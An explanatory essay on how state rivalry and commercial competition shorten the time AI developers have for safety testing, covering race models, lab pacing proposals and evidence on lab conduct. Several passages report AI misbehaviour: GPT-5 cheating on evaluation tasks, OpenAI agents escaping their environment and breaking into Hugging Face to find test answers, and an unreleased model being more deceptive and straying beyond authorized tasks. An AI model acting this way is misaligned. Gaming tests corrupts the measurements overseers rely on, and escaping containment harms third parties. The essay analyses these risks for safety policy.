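# State rivalry and commercial competition as pressures on AI safety

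## Time to correct mistakes, and two kinds of competition

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given date, and also the companies that build them. Nearly all of those companies are American or Chinese. They compete for customers and money, while their two governments compete for security and influence. People who study AI safety worry that either contest can reduce the time developers have to find and fix problems in a system.

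### Rounds of testing

Developers train a frontier model on a huge body of data instead of writing it line by line, and nobody can tell from the training alone how it will behave in every situation. To find its faults, testers set the model tasks and watch what it does. Engineers then change the training or add a safeguard, and the testers repeat the tests, since a change that seems to remove a fault may only hide it or introduce another. One round of finding faults, fixing them and testing again is a *safety iteration*. *Correction time* is the time available for these rounds before someone builds or releases a more capable system.

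METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models for dangerous abilities, ran part of such a round on OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the model's written reasoning found many cases of the model cheating on its tasks. A model that cheats on tests also makes the measurements in the next round unreliable, so METR had OpenAI answer a checklist meant to show whether the results were misleading. METR expected that extending the method to more capable models would take considerable work.

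Part of that work is making the tests. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind METR's original measurements mostly took skilled people eight hours or less, and models were becoming too capable for those tasks to measure. Testers usually pay specialists to do a new task first, to learn how hard it is. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars. Twenty specialists would have to work full time for four weeks before any model could be tested.

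Now suppose that one round takes four months. If twelve months pass between generations of models, the developer can complete three rounds, but if five months pass, it can complete only one. If a new model has 40 serious faults and each round removes half of those remaining, three rounds leave five faults and one round leaves 20. Assuming that each round removes half is probably optimistic, since testers tend to find the easy faults first.

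The number of rounds that fit between generations depends on the ratio of the interval to the length of a round. If AI tools cut a round from four months to two while the interval falls from twelve months to six, there are still three rounds. METR's automated review of GPT-5 is an early example of AI tools saving time. But better models do not reduce the hours that specialists spend on a 32-hour task, so it would be optimistic to expect rounds to shorten as fast as the intervals.

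### Faults that no later round can fix

A company that finds a bug in ordinary software after release can send out a patch. Some AI faults can be fixed this way too, but for others, only the rounds of testing and correction before the failure help.

Developers may be unable to correct mistakes in copies of a model that they no longer control. Many Chinese developers publish their models as *open-weight* systems, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. A developer who later finds a dangerous fault in such a model can publish a better one but cannot recall the first. Harm to outsiders can also make a mistake hard to correct. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development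 in response. The pause gave OpenAI time to look for the cause but could not undo the break-in.

The extreme case is *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Nobody would still have the access needed to fix a fault in such a system. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Even someone who thinks that figure is far too high can accept that faults must be fixed before control is lost.

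### How fast the next model comes

METR's best-known measure of progress is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that the abilities of public models in work relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The *doubling time* is the period in which the longest horizon doubles. If it were four months, for example, the horizon would double during a single round of testing, and newer models would already have surpassed the tested model when the testers finished.

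In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) added the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans back into METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that equal multiples of the horizon are not equally hard to achieve. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

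A stronger objection comes from data on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. That gap alone isn't evidence about how much time there is to correct mistakes, which depends on how fast horizons grow rather than how long they are. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If that holds up, developers have more time to correct mistakes than they would under METR's trend.

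METR's study of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving also gives some evidence on speed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the result as roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the increase probably due to AI doing AI research. At twice the rate, a generation in the example would take six months instead of twelve, leaving room for one round instead of three. It would take a little over nine months at the low end of the range, leaving room for two rounds, and four months at the high end, leaving room for one.

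### Why slow progress would not be enough

Slow scientific progress would not guarantee time for safety, because competition can shorten the interval between model generations even when the science does not speed up. Suppose a company needs at least five months to build a new generation. Without competitive pressure it would take twelve, which leaves time for three rounds of testing on the current model. A rival that releases after ten months takes customers from the company that waits for twelve. The company responds by releasing after eight, and the undercutting can continue until the interval is five months and there is time for only one round of testing.

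Slower science would raise the minimum time each generation takes. If that minimum were eight months, even the most hurried competitors would have time for two rounds of correction. But they would still choose how much longer to take, for the same reasons as before. *Race models*, mathematical games in which rivals choose how much safety to give up for speed, formalize this reasoning. The remedy most people propose is a *common rule*, a limit that binds every competitor at once so that none gains by ignoring it.

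### Who is competing, and how close they are

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. The Chinese field is much wider. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and dozens of others maintain their own families of models. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. By Gul's account, these firms compete with one another as fiercely as with the Americans, so commercial competition is not limited to the United States.

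The Trump administration backs the American companies, and China's *party-state*, the combined authority of the Communist Party and the government, backs the Chinese ones. The two countries are relying on somewhat different kinds of AI. Gray and Gary's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an American economy that depends on frontier models for its expected growth and a Chinese policy of spreading cheaper, narrower AI through industry.

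A *lead* is the number of months by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of ability, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The comparison covers models up to December 2025.

In the spring of 2026, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar figure. It estimated each model's ability from which test tasks the model got right and wrong, and placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied about two months. The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5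 scored 96%. On a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private, the scores were 44% and 78%. CAISI had also chosen its tests before it saw any results, which makes its estimate the more credible of the two.

The same contrast helps explain the much smaller gaps reported in the press. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. These are differences in score, and when both models have nearly mastered a test, a few points can mean a lag of many months.

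In July 2026 America's lead briefly seemed to have disappeared. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the company's flagship until June, in a popular ranking of text models and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). British and American government testers then tried Kimi K3 on hacking tasks and placed it significantly below the newest frontier models (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by October the best open-weight model, from Z.ai, matched the cybersecurity performance of closed American models from six to seven months earlier. In the newest estimate, from late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) describes Chinese models slipping up to nine months behind under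 export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Six to nine months is a reasonable working figure for the gap at the end of 2026.

That figure describes the gap while companies in both countries are racing. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that Chinese models get part of their ability from American ones, through distillation and other routes, so the gap might behave differently if American companies slowed down.

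The gaps between the American companies are much smaller. On Epoch AI's index in October, Anthropic and OpenAI tied for the top score at 169, and Google's best model scored 166. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI had equated an eight-point gap with an average lag of four months. By that rough conversion, three points is about six weeks. A four-month round of testing fits within an eight-month lead but not a six-week one.

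### What each competitor fears losing

A company worries about losing customers, investors and staff. Customers can switch quickly. Xiaomi released its first models in 2025, and within twelve months they accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Investors can move even faster, as when DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025 wiped a trillion dollars off American technology shares. Staff may leave a company because it falls behind or because it races too hard. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in 2026 over what he saw as a reckless race with OpenAI.

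A state fears for its security, its autonomy and its rank. Security is the plainest of these, since a model that is good at breaking into computers can be used against a government's. Autonomy means not depending on a rival for something essential, and it gives Chinese developers a reason to train on Chinese chips that has little to do with price. On rank, *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the congressional U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, opens with the claim that the AI contest will shape the global balance of power for decades. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, was blunter in explaining why America could not pause: "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters."

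A company that loses to a competitor can sell itself, and its staff can find other work, but a state has no such exit. Rival American companies answer to the same government, while no authority above Washington and Beijing can enforce an agreement between them. State rivalry and commercial competition also overlap in practice. For example, Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reported that Anthropic argued for stricter export controls to strengthen American leadership.

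Some argue that competition between companies is the main pressure on safety, because a company's nearest rival is weeks away and each company bears only part of the danger it creates. Others argue that rivalry between states is harder to stop, because no government can make both sides keep a promise. Sceptics answer that the US–China race is largely a story companies tell to escape regulation. Still others hold that a national lead helps safety, because the country in front has time to spend months on testing.

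They disagree on six questions. Do governments restrain AI companies or mostly urge them on? Does anything restrain governments once they are racing themselves? Does *securitization*, presenting an issue as a threat to survival, lead officials to accept risks they would otherwise refuse? How did safety fare in the Manhattan Project and Cold War weapons programs, which were state races against a feared rival? Would a government-led AI project have more or less time for testing than private companies do? Does the Chinese party-state slow its AI companies down or speed them up?

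## The case that competition between companies is the main pressure

Those who see commercial competition as the main pressure on safety argue that the narrow gaps between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google push even a cautious company to cut corners, especially because outsiders would bear much of the damage. They also think the pressure is relatively easy to relieve, since one government has authority over all three companies. Many who hold this view work for these companies.

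### Appeals from inside the industry

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that each country, as well as each company, is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and found that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party's support.

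Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither defected. A company that keeps racing takes the market if its rival slows down and avoids losing it if its rival races. Each company therefore races, even if both would prefer to slow down together.

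In a post titled *An Alien Mind*, quoted by Axios, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that he believed no lab had solved alignment (making an AI's aims match what its developers intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) blamed "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" for making the dangers more acute. He had thought that the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or cyberattacks. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year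 or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would finally seek a global agreement. A company can take only the first step alone, and Anthropic committed to doing so. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and proposed writing speed limits into law.

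Others wanted the companies to act before governments did. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, legislators who wrote state AI laws called on the labs to negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties could verify, because progress would probably outrun legislation. Eight days later, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin still thought the labs' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

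An agreement to limit AI must specify what it limits. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a series of ceilings on how far AI may exceed human ability. Under the proposal, nobody would pass a ceiling without first showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Pachocki suggested setting the ceilings by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A ceiling on it would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks, so the race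 would continue in a part of training that the ceiling does not cover.

### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known race model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) sets out its equations and then extends the model.

Several teams compete to be first to build a transformative AI. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster happens, so a safety level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of disaster. A disaster leaves every team with nothing.

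If there is no disaster, how much the losers get depends on *enmity*. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. At 0.4, losing without a disaster is worth 60% as much as winning without one.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.4. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can win only by lowering its own to 0.3. That would give it a 30% chance of a prize worth 1, for an expected value of 0.3. Losing has the same expected value, because it gives the second team a 50% chance of an outcome worth 0.6, so the team has no reason to undercut the leader. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would gain by undercutting it. The leader therefore chooses 0.5, which is its lead divided by enmity, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity is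 1, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

More teams raise the risk of disaster because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and enmity is 1, the average risk is 42% with two teams and 67% with five. Halving enmity cuts the two-team risk to 23%.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that more information can increase the danger. In the same two-team example, teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's both choose complete safety, because a small cut in safety would raise their chance of winning too little to justify the added danger. When they can see each other's capabilities, the average risk rises from zero to 42%, because a team with a narrow lead then knows how far it must cut safety to stay ahead.

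Bova and colleagues used the model to test a windfall clause, a promise to donate a share of any extremely large profits. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, suppose the teams pledge half the prize to causes that they value 60% as much as winning the money themselves. Winning then matters less to each team, and enmity effectively falls to 0.25. The leader can raise its safety level to 0.8, which cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 20%. But the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, which makes it a common rule on profits.

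Each team in this model makes one decision and never sees how the others respond. The model also does not represent time, so it cannot show how much time is lost to a race.

### What a month of delay is worth

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds a timeline by modelling a takeoff period, from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each company divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Computing power doubles every six months, and capability research speeds up as the models improve.

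Safety research builds up knowledge, and a year of it at the base rate removes about 64% of the danger at each later level of capability. The danger comes from using a model of a given ability and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Gan measures both as a *hazard*, a rate of catastrophe per month. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). An H of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% probability.

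Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also means spending more months with dangerous models in use. The *value of a month*, V, is the net cut in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. Companies that race one another stop slowing down at the point where

V = Nr + κ(N−1)π.

N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly discount rate, the rate at which money loses value by arriving later. π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the market leader, and κ is how strongly a head start improves a company's odds of becoming the leader. With κ at 0.075, a one-month head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a one-year head start by about 2.5.

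With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, κ of 0.075 and π of 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or 8.25% a month. If one company takes an extra month, it loses 0.25% of its expected payoff because the money arrives later, and another 2.5% because its rivals are now more likely to win the prize. Its delay removes only a third of the hazard that a month's delay by all three would remove. A third of 8.25% is 2.75%, which equals the payoff it loses, so it has no reason to slow further.

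If a common rule made all three companies wait a month, their odds of winning would not change. Each would lose 0.25% and avoid a hazard of 8.25%. Under such a rule, the companies would keep slowing down until another month's wait reduced the hazard by only 0.25%, about one thirty-third of the reduction at which they stop when racing.

The gap has two parts. The prize for leadership accounts for most of it. The rest is the *hazard externality*, the part of the danger from one company's speed that falls on others and so does not enter its own choice. Gan calculated what happens in several cases:

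| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three companies, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |

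Computing power grows nearly 3,000-fold in 69 months, so even a research share of 0.06% eventually becomes a large amount.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates. Gan then chose κ so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. Because he assumed that companies race, the model isn't evidence that they do, but it can be used to work out how strong the commercial prize must be if they race at that speed despite such a large danger.

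The prize looks less important if the danger is smaller. At a racing risk of 75%, it accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, averaged over the two orders in which the prize and the hazard externality can be removed. At a racing risk of 25%, it accounts for 44%. Below about 12%, the discount rate and the hazard externality alone would push companies past the 50% research share, so the race occurs in the model even without a prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although those are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff. Someone who accepts those medians could still favor a common rule, but would have less reason to think the prize for leadership drives the race.

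Adding companies raises the value a month must have before a racing company accepts it, from 5.0% with two companies to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. With four, each company reaches the model's limit and puts everything except a fixed 5% for safety into capability research. These results assume that each newcomer has its own computing power and that the industry's total danger at a given speed stays the same. If each newcomer brings its own danger instead, each company may slow down as the number of companies grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five companies.

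A company that slows down alone achieves little. If it drops to the 0.06% share, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, not 6%. Even when every company raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk falls only to 54%, because the companies race harder once the race is less dangerous. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety audits, will not slow the race.

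In the model, open publication would work as well as a common rule. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would fully share the added danger from its own research. In practice, companies publish late and withhold some research. Publication would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

The model also includes only the companies' own losses. Its common rule is the speed that is best for the three companies, so it leaves out the deaths of people who own no part of them. Including those deaths would favor a slower speed, while including the benefits that customers lose by waiting would favor a faster one.

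The 12-month case matters most for the comparison with state rivalry. If something outside the industry, such as a foreign competitor, keeps the companies from waiting more than 12 months, the best common rule reduces the risk only from 75% to 47%. That is still a drop of 28 points, but most of the gain in the unlimited case comes from delays of several years. The Chinese companies are six to nine months behind, so the limit might be even shorter.

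A common rule also raises a legal problem, because competition law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to hold back their products. Even a small chance of prosecution can deter them from discussing one. Gan points out that the Justice Department weighs the effects of qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting instead of banning them outright. He thinks the law could treat an agreement on research speed differently from one on prices, though he does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

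### When companies might restrain each other

In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share for the whole takeoff period and never reacts to what its rival does. This may understate how well voluntary restraint can work, since in practice a company can slow down on condition that its rival does too, and speed up again if the rival cheats.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each choose, at every moment, how fast to advance their AI, from zero to a maximum speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research, rises steadily at less than that maximum. The companies face no danger while the more advanced company's AI stays below the threshold. Once it is above, both face a risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits, and the risk does not shrink as the AI moves further past the threshold.

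Suppose two companies' profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced and by 10% a year if both kept level with the threshold. If they started at the threshold, they would be better off keeping level with it only if racing brought a disaster risk equivalent to more than 10% a year.

When the risk is low enough, the companies race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer stable and they can hold back without government intervention. In between, each company will race or hold back depending on what it expects the other to do, so public promises could matter a great deal. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but a race is still possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as the companies can.

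In the example, two companies could prefer to race at a disaster risk of 9% a year, because they consider only their own profits and not the losses to the rest of society. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies would find it easier to hold back if they took some account of those losses.

Their result on information seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*. When companies can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint becomes harder, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because *Racing to the Precipice* models a single contest, where knowing that a rival is close gives a company a reason to cut safety, whereas in a continuing relationship, seeing what a rival is doing lets a company punish cheating. Frontier development looks more like a continuing relationship, with several releases a year, so openness about internal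 models probably helps. Hidden capabilities are also a problem in practice. Axios reported that, within days of releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced a mathematical proof by a more powerful unreleased model.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn find in a working paper that as more companies enter the race, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed and a smaller share to safety. They describe the paper in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Companies may keep racing even when they expect the race to harm them, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. This would explain why executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. A company in that position can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to stop alone.

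They are more optimistic than Gan that rivals will follow a company that slows down first. In their model, if one company can convincingly commit itself to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on how large the prize is compared with what each company keeps regardless of who wins. With three companies, rivals respond to a small first step by slowing down if the prize is more than three times as large, and by speeding up if it is less. In his main case, it is exactly three times as large. Nobody has measured the real ratio, so economic theory does not settle whether Anthropic's unilateral commitments will lead its rivals to follow.

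Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also warn that when there are only a few companies, restricting their computing power can leave them less for safety as well as for speed. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then giving those that remain enough resources to pursue both.

### Race games with people and language models

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when players who copy whatever succeeds would end up racing. In their model, unsafe development is faster but risks a setback that wipes out a player's gains. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and the prize is near, everyone developing safely is better for the players once the risk exceeds 33%, but safe development spreads only once the risk exceeds 78%. Regulation could solve this dilemma when the risk is between 33% and 78%, but below 33% it would make the players worse off.

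Domingos and Han turned this into an experiment with 341 people. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) repeated it with language models and describe the design in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Two players each represent a company and choose Safe or Unsafe in every round without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earns the player more in every round, whatever the other player does. The game lasts at least five rounds, and from then on has a 20% chance of ending after each one.

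The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, but may then lose everything. The chance of that is the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. In a nine-round game against someone who always plays Safe, always playing Safe as well earns about 59 points, including half of the prize. Playing Unsafe in every round earns about 109 points on average if the maximum risk is 10%, 49 if it is 60% and 12 if it is 90%. Even at 90%, playing Unsafe just once does better than either strategy, earning about 99 points on average, because one unsafe round is enough to win and adds only a 10% risk of losing everything.

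An evolutionary model of the game predicts 99% unsafe play at the lowest risk level, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest. But people played Unsafe in 56% of the first five rounds on average, and the planned comparison found no clear difference between the two higher risk levels. Their later unsafe choices were linked to the opponent's last move, whether they were behind, and how they had started. Winners played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. These patterns fit the idea that competitors respond to one another more than to the size of the danger, although Domingos and Han found most of them in exploratory analyses.

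The language models differed widely over the same five rounds, with GPT-5-nano playing Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%. In games with three to five players, unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, although the economic models might suggest it would. Little can be concluded from these results. When Pham and colleagues audited one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Telling it the consequences of each choice raised its unsafe play from 52% to 61%.

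The human results are also limited evidence about AI companies. The participants were not executives answering to investors, and an unsafe player endangered only its own winnings. The experiment therefore tests how the prize affects risk-taking but leaves out the hazard externality, the risk that unsafe choices impose on others.

### What companies do

Some of the companies' conduct looks like a race. Criddle's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), in the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with months for earlier ones. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two. OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. That may be true of tests that can be automated, but a week of testing will miss problems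 that take two months to find.

Companies have also made parts of their safety policies depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 contained a similar clause, on the grounds that if a rival was already creating a serious danger, Anthropic would add little to it. The argument is reasonable for any one company, but if several companies reason this way, their small additions can add up to a large one that none of them has taken into account.

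The evidence on withheld models is mixed. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI told Fortune that it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted access to it. But OpenAI had never planned to sell that model, and it released GPT-6 Astra the month after the break-in. Calling for rules also burdens a company much less than the rules would, and Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts.

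OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, since the company had planned to release the model in October 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI gave up a product launch during a close race, which a simple race to the bottom would not predict. However, the delay lasted only weeks, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the case doesn't show that a company would accept the four months that a longer round of testing might need.

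Commercial pressure can also favor caution. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which good practices attract staff and customers and rivals then copy them. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which Anthropic practices won them over, and says the companies almost always become more interested in those practices. Amodei is not a neutral source, and he accepts that the race to the bottom is real and that a leading company also speeds up the field. But the mechanism is plausible, particularly for customers. A business that lets an AI agent handle its payments does not want one that lies or exceeds its instructions, so the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market also made it a worse product.

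Demand for reliability works best on faults that customers meet in ordinary use. It does much less about rare disasters, which don't produce a series of complaints, or about harm to people who are not customers. Hugging Face had not bought anything from OpenAI when the agents broke into its systems to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. The agents included an unreleased model that no customer had used yet.

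## The case that rivalry between states is harder to stop

A government can order every AI company on its territory to slow down, but nobody can order the United States or China to do so. The stakes may also be higher between states, because a company that falls behind fears bankruptcy, while a government that expects its rival to gain overwhelming military power may fear subjugation. These two differences are the main argument that state rivalry is harder to stop, and several economists and political scientists have modeled how much they matter.

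### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Scholars of international relations call the absence of any authority above states *anarchy*. States under anarchy can still trade, sign treaties and remain at peace for long periods. But if one state breaks a treaty, no court or police force can make it comply. Kenneth Waltz, who built a theory of international politics on this condition in the 1970s, concluded that states have to provide for their own security.

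In 1978 Robert Jervis analyzed the *security dilemma*, in which one state takes steps for its own safety, its rival feels less safe and responds in kind, and both can end up less secure even if neither wanted a fight. He thought the dilemma was most severe where attack is easier than defense and where states cannot tell a rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones.

Defensive and offensive preparations are hard to tell apart in AI. A model that helps a country find and patch flaws in its own software can also find flaws in a rival's. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments can easily disagree about which is ahead.

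Whether AI favors attackers is less clear. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who worry that it could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defense. Either would leave the rival unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack. James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if the attacker had superintelligence. If Fearon is right and nuclear deterrence survives, the country that comes second may be poorer and less influential than the winner but is probably safe from conquest, so its position is much like that of a company that has lost market share. But even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

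A country that races might lose or provoke a war, as in earlier arms races. AI adds the danger that people lose control of it altogether, and this bears directly on the time available for correction. Rendall and colleagues expect racing governments to leave less time for safety research, divert resources from it, cooperate less on it and keep more of their work secret. Regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom, but they call this "challenging outside the bounds of the sovereign state".

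They also quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. In *Racing to the Precipice*, that attitude corresponds to an enmity close to 1, the level at which teams cut safety the most.

### When a small lead decides the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, adapted that model to two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. Each state again has a capability and gives up some of it for safety, and a disaster hits both. The difference is that the state with the higher score does not always win. If the two scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

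e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race. When m is 0, the winner is random. As m grows, even a tiny lead becomes enough to win.

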